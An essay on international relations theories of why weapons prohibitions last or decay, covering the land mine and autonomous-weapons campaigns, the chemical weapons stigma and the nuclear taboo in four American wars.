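# Why weapons norms and prohibitions endure or decay: theories from international relations

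## What is a weapons norm, and how can one tell whether it is holding?

A weapons norm is a shared understanding that certain actors, usually states, ought not to use, hold or build a certain weapon. Governments have reached such understandings about weapons including poison gas, germ weapons, land mines and nuclear arms, with very uneven results. In the Second World War, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of non-military targets escalated past every restriction, while gas warfare did not, a contrast that Katzenstein (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Legro. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although Admiral Arthur Radford, then the highest-ranking American officer, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them (quoted in Tannenwald 2005,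 *Stigmatizing the Bomb*). Scholars of international relations, who study dealings between states, disagree about why some of these restraints last and others fail.

### Norm, prohibition and taboo

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm as a standard of proper behavior for a given kind of actor. A norm need not be written into law. *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) breaks the definition into an actor, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community has to share this understanding, and the rule has to be specific enough for its members to identify violators.

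Much of what people loosely call norms fails one of these conditions. Jurkovich counts American adults' morning coffee as routine because nobody shames those who don't drink it. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" has strong moral force but assigns no one a duty, and a community that believes it may do no more than feel sad about homelessness. The wish for a world free of nuclear danger also assigns no one a duty. "No state may be the first to use a nuclear weapon" is a norm, because everyone would know who had broken it.

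Disapproval of violations is the usual sign that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink add that those who keep a norm earn praise or, once it is internalized (taken for granted and no longer debated), no reaction at all. This makes internalized norms hard to detect, because there would also be no reaction if no norm existed.

A prohibition is a norm or legal rule that forbids a weapon outright. Much of the law of war instead lets armies keep a weapon and regulates how they use it, for instance by forbidding attacks on civilians. Nuclear weapons could have been either prohibited or regulated. Tannenwald describes a long contest between the traditional military view, that a weapon is morally neutral and everything depends on how a commander uses it, and the view that any nuclear use is wrong. The stricter view prevailed, and it applies to small battlefield bombs as well as those that destroy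 cities.

A taboo is a prohibition that people feel so strongly that they hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain. For Tannenwald, it also involves danger and a bright line, and nobody can foresee the consequences of crossing that line. The taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear case fits the anthropologists' idea imperfectly, because the nuclear powers own the forbidden object and openly prepare to use it. But Tannenwald replies that political and military leaders began to speak of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use to describe, and that a belief can shape choices even when its objective basis is thin. Critics doubt that the belief is so strong. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) reports a survey experiment in which the American public had only a weak aversion to nuclear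 use, and people's answers depended largely on military usefulness. "Prohibition" is therefore the safer word, because calling a norm a taboo is a stronger claim that needs its own evidence.

### Bans on use, possession and development

Prohibitions also differ in which stage of a weapon's life they cover. A use ban leaves states free to own the weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids its parties to use poison gas in war, and for decades afterwards many of them lawfully kept large stocks of it. A possession ban forbids holding the weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 imposes one on the great majority of states, but allows Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States to keep nuclear weapons pending complete disarmament. A development ban forbids creating the weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does for germ weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention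 of 1993 combines all three bans.

How easily outsiders can detect a violation depends on what the ban covers. Victims generally witness the use of a banned weapon, but a state may develop one in a laboratory closed to foreigners. The absence of known violations is therefore weaker evidence that a ban is holding when the ban covers development rather than use.

### Why an unused weapon proves little

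An army that goes through a whole war without using its gas shells may have been restrained by the norm against gas. But its generals may also have thought gas useless, because it drifts with the wind and is a burden to transport. They may have feared that the enemy would use gas in return. Or the war may never have produced a situation in which gas would have helped. If any of these other reasons was sufficient, the army would not have used gas even without the norm.

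The non-use of gas in the Second World War, the best-studied real case, shows how hard it is to separate the reasons for restraint. In *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter in Katzenstein's book, Price and Tannenwald report a near-consensus among historians that several things together prevented its use: each side's threats to retaliate, a general abhorrence reinforced by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and armed forces that were not ready to fight with gas. Price and Tannenwald then point out that the armed forces were unready because legal and moral opposition had stopped them from adopting gas as a standard weapon. They argue that the fear of retaliation also needs explaining, since it did not prevent incendiary raids on cities, which were also horrible and which the enemy could also answer.

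So a norm may have part of its effect through the same causes that rival explanations cite. This point is fair but slightly dangerous, because a scholar who attributes every rival cause to the norm makes the argument impossible to disprove.

A better test is to look for cases in which a state could have gained by breaking the rule and did not. The state must have had the weapon, or been able to get it to the front in time. Its own officers, judging at the time and not with hindsight, must have expected it to help. And the enemy must have been unable to answer in kind. Price and Tannenwald offer several candidates:

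- American forces did not use gas on Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where, on Price and Tannenwald's reading, it would have been enormously effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliation.
- For roughly ten years after 1945 the United States had a virtual monopoly of nuclear weapons. It went through crises over Berlin, Korea, the Chinese offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu, and the besieged French base at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam without using one.
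- In 1991 American officials effectively ruled out nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none, though a small one might have worked on a desert battlefield.

To these Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds Britain's war with non-nuclear Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

Skeptics answer that no vital American interest was at stake in any of the nuclear crises, so the norm was never severely tested. Price and Tannenwald allow that this may be true, but they emphasize that American leaders in the early decades contemplated nuclear use over stakes well short of national survival, whereas people now widely assume that only the direst emergency could justify it. The bombs had not become less powerful, so something else must explain the change. The growth of the Soviet arsenal is an obvious candidate, alongside morality.

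There is a further difficulty, which I think is the more serious one for anybody using the test.

A state that doesn't fear immediate retaliation may still hold back because using the weapon would invite others to use it later, or because the target has a nuclear-armed patron. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, class this "self-deterrence" as a calculating motive rather than a moral one. So when a state gives up an advantage by not using a weapon, that rules out some explanations for its restraint but doesn't prove that a norm caused it. To learn more, researchers have to read what leaders told one another in private, where they had less reason to pose.

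### Four measures of strength

Any such case concerns a single decision, not whether a norm is gaining or losing strength over the years. Finnemore and Sikkink insist that scholars measure that strength separately from the behavior they want to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it uses the norm's strength to explain why states obey and then treats their obedience as proof that the norm is strong.

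Compliance is still the natural place to begin. Assessing it means comparing the record of who has used, held or built the weapon with the opportunities they had to do so. Ten years without use are weak evidence that a norm is holding if there was no war in that time.

States' statements are a second kind of evidence, and their excuses are especially useful. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept relying on land mines in South Korea but explained why it needed them. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to justify. Denials are evidence of a norm for the same reason. In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo would also consider what ordinary publics, rebel groups and private organizations say.

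The treatment of violators includes condemnation, sanctions and, at the extreme, military force. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) link decay to the point when violations spread and others stop denouncing them. Finally, legal membership, meaning which states have joined the treaty, is the easiest to count.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann use slightly different categories, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) summarize in *Norms*. They group treaties and speech together and add implementation, meaning how far states have built the norm into their own institutions. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, observe that assessments of norm strength vary widely with the concepts and theories behind them, and that scholars have often reached competing conclusions.

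Nuclear and chemical weapons show how far the measures can diverge. The norm against nuclear use has had perfect compliance since 1945, but its legal standing is much weaker. The World Court found in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Some 122 states have since backed a treaty that bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Official statements are mixed. Leaders talk of a taboo, yet the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against United Nations resolutions that call nuclear use illegal, and Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. There is no evidence on how violators are treated, because no state has violated the norm since it took shape.

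Syria under Bashar al-Assad is almost the reverse case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, used nerve gas afterwards, and denied doing so. The norm would look healthy from Syria's membership and denials but broken from its conduct. Other states responded unevenly. In 2013 the British Parliament voted down a motion supporting possible military action over a Syrian gas attack, whereas the United States launched air strikes in 2017 and 2018 (Orchard and Wiener, *Norms and Norm Contestation*, 2023).

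### Two starting points and six accounts

Rationalists hold that states weigh consequences, so a government keeps a ban when breaking it would do the state more harm than good. Constructivists hold that states also act on what they consider proper for the kind of state they are. In their view, a government that thinks of itself as civilized may rule out a weapon before weighing the consequences, and its idea of its own interests comes partly from the society of states around it.

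Rationalist and constructivist explanations overlap. A rationalist can count public outrage as a disadvantage of using a weapon, and constructivists accept that revulsion at nuclear weapons is partly a response to what the weapons do. Nor do constructivists claim that a norm guarantees obedience, a point made explicitly in Katzenstein's book. Goddard and Larkin find that the difference between the two explanations matters in practice for small, precisely guided nuclear weapons. A smaller and more accurate bomb removes part of the reason for restraint if leaders have held back because of the scale of destruction or the number of civilian deaths, but not if they have held back because they consider every nuclear weapon unacceptable.

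From these starting points scholars have developed six accounts of why prohibitions last or fail:

- A prohibition lasts when campaigners and governments have made the weapon so shameful that states forgo it even where it would help them.
- A prohibition lasts while each side expects the other to answer a violation with the same weapon.
- Armed services keep the prohibitions that fit their organizational culture, meaning their beliefs about how to fight and win wars, and break the ones that don't.
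- States give up weapons they do not need and keep the ones they do.
- A prohibition lasts when states can check that others are keeping it without exposing themselves to attack.
- A prohibition lasts while few states or organizations are able to build the weapon, and weakens as their number grows.

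## How do campaigns get a weapon banned, and does that make the ban last?

If shame keeps a prohibition alive, somebody first has to make the weapon shameful. Most research on how this happens starts from Finnemore and Sikkink, who divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, a few people push an idea that most governments ignore. In a norm cascade, governments adopt it quickly because others have, and in the end they may internalize it. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons:

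| Stage | Who acts | Motive | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organization | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organizations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise and censure, backed by rewards and sanctions |
| Internalization | Professions, officials, lawyers | Conformity that has become automatic | Training, habit, law |

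### From emergence to internalization

Norm entrepreneurs, the people and organizations that campaign for a new norm, often have nothing obvious to gain. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade army commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state, so their success depends a lot on how they describe the problem. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that name, since many people value male circumcision. They won more support once they renamed it "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

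The emergence stage ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has accepted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink find that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have accepted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, roughly a third of those that existed then. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years, including some where no domestic movement was demanding it.

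Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fall short of its purpose without that state. France and Britain, which both produced land mines, may well have been critical to banning them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

Past the tipping point, governments join largely to be members in good standing of international society. They want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries say about it. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. If this is right, governments that feel insecure about their standing should be the most eager to sign. Internalization happens more quietly, through professional training and repetition, until few people would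 think of debating whether medics should have immunity in war.

### How long should such a ban last?

The model implies that an internalized ban is the most durable kind, because nobody considers whether to keep it. Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms succeed. Clear, specific rules should do better than vague ones, as should rules that have already survived challenges. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people seem to spread especially well when the harm has a short, direct cause. That might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign that many of the same people organized never reached a tipping point.

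Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle has no stage for decay. They acknowledge that many norms never reach the tipping point, that new norms compete with established ones, and that losing a war can discredit the loser's ideas, but they don't explain how a state comes to abandon a ban it has accepted.

The motives they assign to the cascade suggest one way it could happen. A government that signed to win the esteem of others has less reason to stay in the treaty if its neighbors stop watching or caring, or if an invasion makes their opinion seem unimportant. So although a rush of signatures is good evidence of a cascade, it is rather poor evidence that governments have internalized the norm.

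Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why norms reach a tipping point, or a way to predict when they will. The one-third figure comes from looking back at norms that spread.

### The campaign against land mines

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that a person sets off by stepping on it or touching a wire. Armies laid enormous numbers of them for most of the twentieth century, and a 1980 agreement regulated how they were used but did not ban them. In December 1997, five years after an organized campaign began, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans using, stockpiling, making and transferring them. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price (1998) gives much of the credit to people outside government and identifies four things they did.

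Governments had treated mines as ordinary equipment and were not looking for a crisis, so campaigners first had to turn mines into an issue. Surgeons and aid workers in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan were treating large numbers of amputees, many of them farmers and children injured long after the fighting had moved on. Campaigners publicized photographs of the injured and an estimate of about 26,000 casualties a year.

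The campaigners also built a network. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand groups had joined within five years. The campaigners found allies in government too. Senator Patrick Leahy got a moratorium on American landmine exports through Congress in 1992, and Belgium banned landmines in 1995. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference of sympathetic governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a ban.

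Price calls the next technique grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbid weapons that cause needless suffering. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, so campaigners could argue that mines already violated the rules. They also compared mines with chemical weapons, which most governments had long agreed to condemn. Governments that accepted the older rules found it awkward to explain why mines should be an exception.

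Finally, the campaign shifted the burden of proof. Critics of a weapon normally have to show that its harm outweighs its military value. Campaigners instead kept asking governments to justify mines in public, which Price calls a transnational Socratic method. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts, written with military experts, found little evidence that mines had decided any of them. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

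Price's account explains well why mines became an issue when they did, since they had not suddenly become more cruel. It is weaker evidence that moral pressure can overcome military need. If experienced officers doubted that mines were useful, many armies may have been giving up a weapon they didn't need. Price also wrote within months of the signing, too early to know whether the ban would last.

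### Resistance and the consensus rule

New norms also have organized opponents. In *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change*, Alan Bloomfield (2016) calls actors who defend existing rules against norm entrepreneurs "antipreneurs". They start with an advantage because the old rule stays in force if nothing happens. An entrepreneur has to win over a critical mass of states and get a text through every stage of a negotiation, while an antipreneur only has to block it at one. Antipreneurs can stall by disputing the agenda, asking for more study, insisting that existing law is enough, or weakening the wording.

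This kind of resistance works well in forums that decide by consensus, such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

Land mine campaigners tried that forum first, but in May 1996 its members agreed only on tighter regulation. Axworthy's invitation was a way to negotiate a ban outside it. When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the text of the ban, their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for South Korea and a longer transition, didn't get what it wanted, and stayed out of the treaty.

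Consensus still has an advantage, because a ban that every major military power has accepted covers the states most likely to have the weapon. In 1995 the members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States had been developing such lasers and dropped its opposition shortly before the ban was adopted. A ban is therefore possible under the consensus rule, but only if the state that most wants the weapon consents.

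### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on them, and several of its members took part in the mine campaign.

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) think the campaign against autonomous weapons copied earlier successes too closely. They compare it with the campaigns on blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter smaller explosives. Campaigners could show the public a land mine, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret, so it is much harder to say exactly what a treaty should ban. Autonomous weapons also had hardly any visible victims at the time, while mines had thousands. Armies expected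 far more from autonomy than they ever had from mines.

Rosert and Sauer also doubt the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, since better machines might be able to. They think it is safer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill offends human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They want states to adopt a duty to keep humans in control of force instead of banning a category of weapon, and they would look beyond the forum that works by consensus.

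The campaign nevertheless stayed in Geneva for years. The convention's previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without a deal after eight years of discussion. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that Washington had argued such weapons could have benefits such as precision. The mine campaign had shifted the burden of proof to the weapon's defenders, but here it stayed with the critics.

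The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, the year UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons was broad. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Outside reports give similar figures. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 states support "binding rules". The summary in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) gives "nearly 100", but describes them as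 backing a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Reuters' wording is safer, because a binding instrument could prohibit some systems and only regulate others.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft text changed in the closing days. By Thursday evening someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though its legal force was already in question. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

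Under the final mandate, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, so the account needs checking. ABC News confirms the word "elaborate" and the 2028 date. Reuters confirms that negotiators argued for hours over a handful of words, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Neither confirms which words Russia rejected behind closed doors. In the headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally, whereas Reuters reports that Russia weakened the outcome and lists the United States among the opponents of binding rules. Løvold's account of the last night is also mostly about Russia.

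People disagreed more about how much the result mattered. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to just talk for a fourteenth year. The mandate is more than the 2021 conference produced, but the states that objected to negotiating a treaty in 2026 can still refuse one in 2028.

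Ninety-eight states, about half of the world's total, have backed negotiations on autonomous weapons, but no treaty has followed. This fits poorly with the tipping point of one third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, although backing negotiations is a smaller commitment than accepting a rule. Their other condition, that critical states join, is probably the better explanation. The mine campaign won over Britain and France, while the leading developers of autonomous weapons are among those resisting.

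### Can a treaty bind the states that refuse it?

Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention, Reuters reports. They hope a treaty among willing states would stigmatize the weapon so much that the major powers would avoid it too. In *Norms without the Great Powers*, Adam Bower (2015) argues that the mine treaty has had this effect, changing the conduct even of states that never joined.

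The United States is the best example for Bower's side. It kept its moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines for decades, and its only known use of them since the 1991 Gulf War is a single reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 the Obama administration confined their use to Korea. Worldwide, about a dozen countries still make mines or reserve the right to, down from more than fifty.

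American restraint is a weak test, though. For most of those years American forces were chasing insurgents or occupying cities, where mines would have endangered their own patrols. The policy also changed with the president. The Trump administration lifted the geographic limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024, as Russian infantry advanced, it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

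Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it has mined Ukrainian territory on a vast scale since 2022. Several members have left the treaty, as Swissinfo noted before the Geneva conference.

The stigma seems to have made mines more embarrassing and harder to buy, mainly for countries whose allies had signed the treaty, without stopping states that badly wanted them. A treaty on autonomous weapons among a hundred willing states could put similar pressure on the United States through its allies, but it would require a larger sacrifice. The mine campaign had retired generals who would testify that armies could give up mines with little loss, and few generals are likely to say that about autonomous drones.

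## Does moral stigma stop states from using a weapon that would help them?

Poison gas and nuclear weapons are better tests of whether stigma can outweigh military need than land mines, which many armies could manage without. Officers repeatedly judged that gas and nuclear weapons would help. Price and Tannenwald argue that states would have used both more often without the stigma, though they accept that chance and the fear of retaliation also mattered. Before people could have a special dread of gas or of a small nuclear bomb, they had to start treating it as a different kind of weapon from a shell or a firebomb.

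### How poison gas became uncivilized

Gas is not obviously crueler than shrapnel or fire. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asks why it was stigmatized when so many other new weapons were not. Military staffs often rated gas highly, which counts against the common answer that armies ban only what they find useless. Price and Tannenwald name Dunkirk and the D-Day landings as occasions when gas would have been enormously useful. They prefer a historical explanation in which chance played a large part.

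Luck first played a part at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban was unimportant. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, it argued that gas was no worse than blowing men to pieces with howitzers.

After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both lobbied by exaggerating the danger of gas, although soldiers could protect themselves against it better than against most other new weapons. In 1921 a *New York Times* headline, drawing on reports from the American Chemical Warfare Service, announced that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas were making much the same claims, so nobody corrected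 the exaggeration until it was too late. The campaign backfired by producing demands for a ban. By December 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming the public's feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban anyway. Hughes would have settled for less if other delegations had resisted, but they did not, because they thought the clause repeated the Hague rule and would change little. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol three years later.

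The word "civilized" entered the debate with the Hague rule, which bound its signatories only when they fought one another. Taking part in such rules was becoming a sign that a state belonged to a European society of states. This made it harder for members to gas one another but easier to gas people whom Europeans considered outsiders, as Italy did in Ethiopia.

Price and Tannenwald judge the norm's growth by what people were still willing to argue. In the 1920s Senator David Reed could tell the US Senate that gas was kinder than bayonets and machine guns. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, denied it until the last year of the war and then pleaded self-defense, but never claimed that gas was humane. Past non-use also became a reason not to use gas. At a Senate hearing about Iraq, somebody remarked that even Hitler had not used gas (meaning on the battlefield), though no one present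 knew why. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price describes a dotted line that became a solid red one as the years without use passed, while the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing.

Price (2013) thought the gas attack that killed large numbers of people in Syria in August 2013 was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons, since both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was wide. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) adds that the United States and others acted in response to gas when they had not acted over more than 100,000 earlier casualties. Syria's later nerve gas attacks make the first judgment look premature, but there is still a striking contrast between the response to gas and the response to the earlier casualties.

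Price may slightly overstate the role of chance. The Hague delegates also banned poison, with little discussion, because hardly anyone questioned that rule. Half a century earlier, during the Crimean War, the British rejected a plan to use choking smoke from ships because they thought no honorable combatant could use it. The public already thought poison dishonorable when the lobbyists of the 1920s were frightening them.

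### How a stigma could restrain a president

Tannenwald identifies three ways in which the nuclear taboo influenced American decisions. Presidents worried about opinion at home. They also worried about opinion abroad, because they thought the United States needed goodwill to lead its alliance. And some were personally convinced that using the bomb was wrong, or that a country like theirs did not do such things. Opinion at home and abroad can restrain even a leader who sees nothing wrong with the bomb, because using it would lose them support.

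A norm can also change what officials regard as an option. Once they put all nuclear weapons in a separate category of "weapons of mass destruction", they may stop asking for studies of how to use them. Troops then don't train to use them, and planners report that the weapons are impractical. Tannenwald also describes a "permissive" effect, in which people who concentrate on the forbidden category may be less troubled by equal destruction from other weapons.

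Tannenwald reads the records of what officials said to distinguish a norm's effect from other causes. If only material considerations mattered, officials should have discussed escalation, the number of bombs and military results, but if a norm mattered, some of them should also have mentioned it, either as a nuisance or as a reason in its own right. She also asks whether the officials who wanted to use the bomb had to justify themselves, or those who didn't. All four of her cases are wars in which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation.

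### Four American wars

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, before the nuclear taboo existed. Incendiary raids had already burned down much of urban Japan, and most officials who knew of the atomic bomb assumed they would use it when it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. The few officials with doubts had to persuade the others, and they failed. Afterwards, 80 percent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing. Neither Japan nor America's opponents in later wars could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so deterrence cannot explain why the United States used the bomb only against Japan. But the stakes also differed, because none of the later wars was a total war.

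In Korea five years later, American leaders hesitated to use atomic bombs. Chinese troops entered the war in late November 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for not using the bomb. The United States had too few to spare any from the defense of Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and if the bomb failed to be decisive, it would no longer frighten anyone. But a State Department officer had already warned that the world would react differently to an atomic attack than to ordinary bombing, even if the military results were the same. When President Truman let slip that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. Diplomats also reported complaints that Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

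Tannenwald suspects that the stigma lay behind some of the military reasons. Officers who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to find targets in Korea than officers who opposed it. In March 1951 a research group told General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, that there were many large targets but that American forces were poorly prepared to attack them. Tannenwald attributes the lack of preparation partly to Truman's reluctance, after Hiroshima, to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons. That is plausible, although a small stockpile would have slowed such planning anyway.

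The best evidence comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, because the minutes of the National Security Council record what he and his advisers said in private. Nuclear use in Korea came up seven times in the spring of 1953. Bombs were no longer scarce, since the stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187. Eisenhower called them "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around them. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use one given the state of world opinion. Both men seemed more worried about world opinion than about Soviet retaliation. They were not trying to impress a foreign audience, and they would hardly have discussed how to destroy a taboo they did not think existed.

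The minutes also show that the taboo was far from absolute. In May 1953 the Council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks collapsed. Mustard gas would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and atomic weapons would then kill them in the open, breaking two prohibitions. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that luck played a part, but argues that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision.

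In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a small non-nuclear enemy without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Officials did fear a wider war with China, which is a material reason for restraint. The Joint Chiefs, however, thought this risk was smaller than civilian leaders did.

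Many of Kennedy's and Johnson's officials also thought nuclear use was wrong. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy rested on a threat to do so. In 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, which the aide marked "virtually unthinkable". When the military began a secret study of nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968, officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

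Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, wanted the United States to use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1965 he described some hypothetical designs to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosive would go off above the battlefield but have only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed all of the designs, even though Cohen had removed most of the usual objections, including the destruction of cities. He concluded that officials could not accept setting off any nuclear explosive in war.

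President Nixon had fewer scruples. In the fall of 1969 his staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a huge assault on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon canceled it after mass protests in October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have held back if he could have used the weapons secretly.

By the Gulf War of 1991, political leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided not to reply with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Colin Powell, the highest-ranking military officer, told the defense secretary that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. An official told Tannenwald that Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, had said, "we just don't do things like that".

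The 1991 Gulf War is the weakest of Tannenwald's four cases, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional weapons partly because the stigma had driven leaders to look for alternatives. That may be so, but armies would want accurate bombs even without the stigma. The war gives her clearest example of the permissive effect, in which the stigma against nuclear weapons makes other destructive weapons seem more acceptable. American officials said they could do equivalent damage without the moral burden of using nuclear weapons. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, which officers said had a blast like that of a small nuclear weapon. It also wrecked Iraq's power and water systems, which led to a great many civilian deaths from disease and shortages.

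The documents support some of Tannenwald's mechanisms better than others. Her evidence about public opinion in 1953 comes from minutes taken at the time. Her evidence for personal conviction relies more on memoirs and interviews, in which former officials had reason to present themselves well. But the 1967 memo was not written for the public, and neither were the notes of a 1968 meeting, which also called atomic weapons unthinkable. All of this evidence is American. Tannenwald allows that governments elsewhere, perhaps in Israel or Pakistan, may respect the taboo mainly because others hold it.

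### Taboo, tradition or convention?

T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes non-use as a tradition, an obligation that has grown out of repeated practice. Paul thinks "taboo" is the wrong word because nuclear states announce the circumstances in which they would use their weapons, whereas people don't weigh the advantages of cannibalism. The tradition began with the weapon's appalling effects and with concern for reputation. A state that used a nuclear weapon would look brutal, signal bad intentions and set a precedent that others might follow. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted other countries to do without the bomb, and could hardly ask that while using it on countries that had none. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of nineteen "peril-filled years" without nuclear use, and each further year made breaking the tradition seem more serious.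 Paul thinks moral arguments matter mostly because they increase the damage that nuclear use would do to a state's reputation.

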